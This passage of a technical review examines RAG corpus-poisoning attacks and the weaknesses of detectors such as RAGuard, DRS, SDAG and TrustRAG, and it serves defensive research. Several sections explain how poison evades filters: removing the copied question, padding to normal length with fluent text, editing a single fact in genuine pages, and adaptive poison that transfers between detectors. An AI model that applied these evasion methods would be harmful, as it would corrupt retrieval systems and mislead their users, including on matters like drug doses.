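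A passage's influence on the answer doesn't show whether the passage is true, whatever threshold a detector uses. Suppose two passages differ only in the year they give for the bridge's opening, 1932 or 1951, and the model has no prior information about the bridge. Which year is correct has no effect on the model's computation, so a detector that uses only that computation must give the same result in either case. It can still respond to how a passage is written, or to conflict with other passages or with what the model learned in training.

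Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence, and Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that it is causal. A poisoned passage early in the input can change how the model represents the clean passages after it. The answer may then attend to those clean passages, and a score based on attention from the answer would miss the poison's indirect influence.

### Blocking attention between documents

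*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, February 2026) proposes SDAG, a defence designed to close that route. SDAG stops the tokens of one retrieved document from attending to those of another. Each document is processed with the task instructions but separately from the others. The question and the answer can still attend to all the documents, so SDAG doesn't have to identify which one is poisoned.

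They tested it with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages and 1,000 questions per benchmark, placing the poison directly among the retrieved documents. These are attack success rates for Llama 8B with five documents retrieved:

| Benchmark and poisoned documents | No defence | RAGDefender | SDAG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one | 68% | 70% | 41% | 50% |
| Natural Questions, one | 41% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
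| HotpotQA, two | 77% | 32% | 63% | 28% |
| Natural Questions, two | 52% | 19% | 39% | 16% |

As expected of a cluster filter, RAGDefender did little against a single poisoned document but was much more effective against two. SDAG worked better against one than against two. Combining the defenses worked best against two documents, but on HotpotQA with one document, the combination did worse than SDAG alone.

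SDAG requires control over the model's attention, which providers of closed models don't offer. It also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, until Dekel and colleagues briefly trained the model to work with it.

Dekel and colleagues' explanation, that poison interferes with the clean documents, can't account for all of SDAG's benefit. In the main single-document test, the poisoned document came last, and these models can't attend to later text, so the clean documents were already shielded from it. SDAG may have worked there by preventing the poisoned document from attending to the clean ones before it. The team reports similar results with the poison in other positions.

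### Strong poison need not be far from clean text

The same experiments bear directly on embedding space. For each question, Dekel and colleagues generated five poisoned documents supporting the same false answer. They then compared the one closest to the centre of the clean retrieved documents with the one furthest from it. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with one poisoned document among five:

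| Model | No defence, closest | No defence, furthest | SDAG, closest | SDAG, furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 42% | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 51% | 46% | 31% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 53% | 33% | 23% |

The poisoned documents closest to clean text worked best in every case. If poison had to be far from clean text to be strong, they should have worked worst. Their advantage without a defence is only 3 to 5 percentage points, so moving closer to clean text strengthens an attack only slightly, but evidently does not weaken it.

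Dekel and colleagues also split the questions by whether the poison lay further from the clean centre than the clean set's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two clean documents. They used the furthest documents for this analysis because the other ways of choosing poison produced too few such cases. Most of the poison was therefore no further from the centre than some clean documents were from each other. The defended system again did better when the poison was distant, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different questions.

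Choudhary and colleagues' argument is compatible with this result. A retriever's encoder usually embeds a document before anyone asks the question, but the document influences the answer later, when the language model reads it alongside the other retrieved documents. A document can therefore have an ordinary embedding and still dominate the answer. Levi's output embeddings don't measure this influence either, since they represent the text the model generates rather than the documents it reads.

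So a successful attack may be detectable by some signal without being an outlier in embedding space. The influence argument supports checks during generation, but it gives no reason to expect checks at ingestion to work, and it doesn't change Pathak and Sharma's limit on them.

Two attacks from 2026 partly evaded detectors that look for unusual embeddings. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) injected one document per question and produced the target answer 57.5% of the time on Natural Questions. A learned detector and one based on Mahalanobis distance caught only 31.6% to 34.2% of those documents. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) injected ten documents per question and, against an Isolation Forest, succeeded 76% of the time on HotpotQA, 41% to 44% on Natural Questions and 23% to 25% on MS-MARCO.

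Small factual changes can be harder still to detect. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) combined an embedding-outlier check with four other signals, including tests for contradictions within and between documents. Their system caught every case where they had added malicious instructions to a document, but none where they had swapped names or numbers. Each test had only about 15 poisoned cases, and the researchers edited existing documents, which most RAG attackers can't do. But an attacker who can only add text could upload an altered copy of a genuine page.

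## Whether reported detection rates would hold in use

Many published filters catch nearly all the poisoned passages in their own tests. Supporters of detection cite these results, but critics suspect the test passages were unusually easy to recognise. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym compared how researchers built their poisoned passages with how well filters caught them. They found two unintended features that could make the poison easier to detect. Many passages contained the target question word for word, and some differed sharply in length from the clean texts around them.

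### The copied question and the unusual length

An evaluator can measure both features before running any detector. Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include the whole target question, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean texts.

On Kumar and Sahaym's medical corpus, containment was 1 and length overlap was 0. The poisoned passages typically had about 42 words, fewer than almost any clean text, so a detector that only counted words had an AUROC of 1.000. On Natural Questions, clean texts vary so much in length that every poisoned passage fell within the normal range, but containment was still 1.

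PoisonedRAG's code adds the question to each passage, but the downloadable archive stores the passages without the question. Researchers who use the archive unchanged therefore test a different attack from those who run the code.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In 8 of them, including those of TrustRAG and RAGDefender, the poison verifiably contained the question. In another 5, the poison had a length or repetition cue instead, and in 2 it had neither. The published material was not enough to classify the other 6.

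D-SCAN, the attention-based detector, is one of the five. The poisoned documents in its test had 119 to 162 words, and the clean ones had exactly 100. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999, better than the 0.83 to 0.93 reported for D-SCAN. D-SCAN divides each document's attention by the document's length, so the difference in length could have affected its scores, though this doesn't prove that D-SCAN relied on length.

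The survey also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. Some of the methods, such as PRA-RAG, combine passages instead of flagging them, so the omission isn't always an oversight. For a detector it is a serious gap, because a filter that deleted every passage would have a miss rate of zero.

### What RAGuard checks

The clearest test of the copied question involved RAGuard, the defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. (The slow defence that Yin and colleagues timed is a different system with the same name.) RAGuard fetches 15 passages instead of 5 and splits each in half. For each half it calculates f, the logarithm of the perplexity, then computes three scores:

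PD = f(first half) − f(second half)

PM = max( f(first half), f(second half) )

TS = similarity between the passage and the question

It removes a passage if PD is unusually high or low, or if PM or TS is unusually high. Unusually high or low means in the top or bottom 2.5% of scores for 1,000 texts sampled from the corpus. The three checks have four cut-offs, so together they should flag at most 10% of clean texts if those texts resemble the sample. The model then reads the best five remaining passages.

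Copying the question into a passage can affect two of these scores. It makes the passage more similar to the question, and it may make the first half of the passage read differently from the second.

In the original evaluation, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. On HotpotQA, it missed 5.9%, with a false-positive rate of 9.9%. When GPT-4 and human writers reworded the poisoned passages, RAGuard still missed less than 8% of them on every benchmark.

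Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. With only the PD and TS checks, the false-positive rate on Natural Questions was 40.0%. The full system removes everything that either check would remove, so its false-positive rate on the same passages must be at least 40.0%. Either some of the rates are wrong or the tests followed different procedures.

The paper also offers a guarantee, which turns out to be very weak. If p is the probability that a retrieved text is poisoned and survives the filter, and the model answers correctly whenever most of its k passages are clean, then

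accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓ (½ − p)² p

The largest possible value of c is 1/162, when p is 1/6. The guaranteed accuracy with five passages is therefore at most about 3%, and it falls towards zero as the filter gets closer to perfect.

### Deleting the question

Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented RAGuard and ran it on the Natural Questions passages from PoisonedRAG, first as the attack's code inserts them and then with only the copied question deleted. They also tried a simple detector that just looks for the question in the passage:

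| | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| RAGuard, miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| RAGuard, false-positive rate | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Question search, AUROC | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| Question search, miss rate | 0% | 88.2% |
| Question search, false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.3% |

This is strong evidence that RAGuard depended heavily on the copied question, because nothing else about the passages changed. When the passages contained the question, searching for it worked better than RAGuard's three checks.

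The 19.1% miss rate is five times the published rate. Part of the gap may come from the re-implementation, which used a different retriever and set its thresholds using at most 200 clean texts. The original evaluation also focused on white-box attacks, whose wording may be easier for perplexity checks to catch.

Deleting the question in this test only slightly reduced the share of passages that the system retrieved for their target, from 99% to 93%. The corpus had only 24,295 documents, so there was little competition. In Zou and colleagues' tests on the full corpus of 2.7 million texts, leaving out the question cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 69%. A filter that forces attackers to stop copying questions is therefore useful, but it is far from enough if the attack still succeeds 69% of the time.

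### DRS on four corpora

DRS, which looks for shifts along directions in which clean embeddings vary little, did badly even when the poison contained the question. These are the results with its threshold designed to flag 1% of clean texts:

| Corpus | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate if 5% false positives are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85.4% | 15.4% | 97.0% |
| Medical | 70.0% | 3.5% | 63.5% |
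| Financial | 83.3% | 9.4% | 90.4% |
| Legal | 81.6% | 12.8% | 89.7% |

On Natural Questions, DRS flagged 14.6% of the poisoned texts and 15.4% of the clean ones, which is no better than flagging texts at random. It did best on the medical corpus, with an AUROC of 0.882, but still missed seven in ten poisoned texts.

These results considerably weaken the case for detecting poisoned texts as embedding outliers, because DRS is based on the same idea as the Mahalanobis detector that Xian and colleagues proposed. Kumar and Sahaym didn't test that detector, so the results don't refute it.

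### How a good ranking can hide a useless threshold

A change to the poison can leave the AUROC high but make the threshold useless. Suppose that a detector flags scores above 0.5 and that four clean passages score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. An attacker then changes three poisoned passages:

| | Scores of the poisoned passages | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 |
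| After the change | 0.04, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.92 | 3 of 3 |

After the change, the poisoned passage still scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean passage. A threshold of 0.10 would catch two of the three poisoned passages with no false alarms, but the operator chose 0.5 using the old kind of poison and has no reason to change it.

Kumar and Sahaym's own detector, a neural network, missed 98.6% of the medical poison even though its AUROC was 0.953. It had learned to flag short passages, but the researchers had padded the poison to normal length with shuffled words from clean texts. The padding raised the share of injected poison that reached the model from 0% to 94%.

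A version of the detector without document length as an input missed only 2.6% of these padded passages, so the text still contained usable evidence that the length feature had overridden. An operator who didn't know the cause could reset the threshold using clean scores, but this helped much less. In a test with ordinary sentences as padding, resetting the threshold lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

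Padding the poison with ordinary sentences also helped it pass perplexity checks. RAGuard's miss rate on the medical corpus rose from 0% to 51.9% with this padding, but was 0% when the padding was shuffled words. Kumar and Sahaym therefore don't count the increase as an effect of length, since fluent padding lowers a passage's average perplexity. This helps explain the failure but offers operators little reassurance, because an attacker would naturally choose fluent text.

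No threshold can help if the detector's scores don't separate poisoned passages from clean ones. When the researchers removed both cues from the medical poison, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing. This also made the attack much less effective, since the system retrieved only 18% of those passages for their target questions. But an attacker can avoid this trade-off. When the researchers instead changed the key fact in genuine medical passages, the system retrieved 96% of the altered passages and the detector missed them all.

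Poison written to evade one detector may evade others. The adaptive attack on Kumar and Sahaym's detector also got 89.7% of its poisoned documents past RAGuard, though the attacker had never tuned them against RAGuard. TrustRAG's filter missed only 6.9% of the poisoned documents, but it removed 48.7% of the clean passages.

### How far to trust the re-tests

Kumar and Sahaym's experiments are small. The four corpora have between 21,000 and about 33,500 documents, and each result comes from 40 questions. All the main comparisons use one retriever, with 384-dimensional embeddings, and no reranker. Kumar and Sahaym also wrote most of the poison themselves from published templates. The deletion test is the most convincing part of the study because it used passages written by Zou and colleagues.

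The researchers ran released code only for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. They re-implemented seven other published defences, and mistakes in re-implementation can greatly change the results. When they first fitted DRS, they used only 199 documents in 384 dimensions, and it appeared to catch almost all the poison because it was also flagging most of the clean texts. They corrected that error, but the other re-implementations could contain unnoticed ones.

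The two cues also don't reliably predict which defences will fail. In 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, the cue pointed in the wrong direction. A cue in the test poison is a good reason to doubt a near-perfect result, but an evaluator still has to remove the cue and rerun the test to check.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

A broader comparison had already raised doubts about detection. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also developed CorruptRAG, tested 13 attacks against seven defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Seven of the attacks plant a chosen false answer, and the other six try to make the system refuse to answer. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini with five retrieved passages.

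Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 62% of questions on Natural Questions, well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Much of the difference seems to depend on which model writes the false claims. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. These are the detection results for the 62% version:

| Defence | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Attack success |
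|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Embedding norm | 100% | 0% | 61% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 0% | 3% | 5% |

The perplexity and norm filters flagged essentially nothing. The team attributes this to a corpus mixing texts from many sources, so that no single threshold suits them all. That is plausible, but the team doesn't explain how it chose the thresholds. A false-positive rate of zero suggests that the thresholds were too lenient, and stricter ones might have caught some of the poison.

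A few of the benchmark's other detection figures contradict each other. Against one version of CorruptRAG, the perplexity filter's reported miss rate and false-positive rate are both 0%, which would mean it classified every text correctly, but its reported accuracy is only 14%. The attack still succeeded 89% of the time, so the 0% miss rate is almost certainly an error.

The most useful detection results come from expanded versions of each benchmark, with either 5 or 30 clean texts added for every target question. The added texts support the correct answer, but each begins with the question, as the poisoned texts do. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG's false-positive rate rose from 3% to 94% with 5 added texts and to 99% with 30.

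TrustRAG's filter could do more harm than the attack. On SQuAD, a benchmark based on Wikipedia articles, PoisonedRAG succeeded only 4% of the time without a defence when the corpus had 30 added texts per question. With TrustRAG, the attack's success rate rose to 6% and correct answers fell from 89% to 53%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the filter often deleted all five retrieved passages even when every one was harmless.

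The added texts are artificial, and few encyclopaedia articles begin with a reader's question. But help pages and forum threads often do, and several may give the same answer. On a company's support site, a detector that treats copied questions or similar passages as suspicious could remove the most useful pages.

The false-positive rate for the same filter can therefore vary widely between tests. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* reports a rate of 55.2% for TrustRAG on Natural Questions with PoisonedRAG passages, compared with 3% in the benchmark. An operator can't use either figure to predict the rate in their own system and has to measure it on the organisation's own documents.

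### False alarms across a whole corpus

Even a filter that kept its advertised false-positive rate would raise far more false alarms than real ones, because poison is so rare. If a corpus has P poisoned texts and C clean ones, a detector that catches a share r of the poison and wrongly flags a share f of the clean texts gives

share of alerts that are real = Pr / (Pr + Cf)

Take the Natural Questions corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts, add five poisoned passages and assume that the detector catches all five:

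| False-positive rate | Clean texts flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 268,147 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 26,815 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 2,681 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 27 | 16% |

At 1%, a reviewer would have to read about 5,400 flagged texts for each poisoned one. Reading the whole list would take about 890 hours at two minutes per text, or 22 40-hour weeks.

A false-positive rate of 0.001% would make the list manageable, but an operator would struggle to set the threshold for it. On average, only one clean text in 100,000 should score above that threshold, so a reliable estimate needs several hundred thousand clean texts. The thresholds in Kumar and Sahaym's tests came from a few hundred clean texts at most. A stricter threshold would also miss more poison, and the table assumes the detector misses none.

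### What review and quarantine could absorb

The workload is much smaller if the operator checks only new documents. A hospital or company that adds 1,000 documents a day would get about ten false alarms at a 1% rate, which one person could review in 20 minutes. At the 10.3% rate DRS averaged in the re-tests, it would get 103 false alarms, which would take about three and a half hours to review. A service that takes in a million web pages a day would get 10,000 false alarms even at 1%, far too many for people to read.

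Review also works only if the reviewer can recognise a false claim. A fluent passage with the wrong drug dose may look fine to anyone who doesn't check the dose, and a reviewer who has approved thousands of harmless texts could easily approve that one too. For important subjects, review would probably take longer than two minutes per document.

Quarantine limits the damage from poisoned documents by keeping flagged documents out of search results until someone has reviewed them. How much this disrupts searches depends on which documents the detector flags. Users will hardly notice if most of them are rarely returned. But Pathak and Sharma's gate flagged most of the natural hubs, which searches return most often, and pages on new subjects are also likely to be flagged.

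People can't review retrieved passages before the user expects an answer, so filtering has to be automatic. If five passages are retrieved per question and errors are independent, a filter that wrongly removes 1% of clean passages will remove at least one for about 4.9% of questions. At RAGuard's 6.5% in the re-test, that rises to 1 − 0.935⁵, or 28.5% of questions. Passages retrieved for the same question often resemble each other, so the errors may not be independent. In the extreme case, a 1% rate would remove all five passages for 1% of questions and none for the rest.

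Many of these wrongful removals would do no harm. But Zhang and colleagues found that for most Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five passages supported the correct answer. A filter that wrongly removes 1% of clean passages would remove that passage for about one such question in a hundred. RAGuard replaces removed passages with others from further down the ranking, but these may not contain the answer.

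The score detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested have a false-positive rate per question, so a 1% rate affects 1% of questions rather than 4.9%. But the users who ask those questions get no answer.

An operator could instead leave suspicious passages in place and warn the model to be careful. Dahal and Xiong tested a general warning about unreliable evidence on Llama 3 8B, with one poisoned passage per question. With the warning, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A newer model might use the warning better, but until someone shows that it does, removing a flagged passage is safer than relying on the model to discount it.
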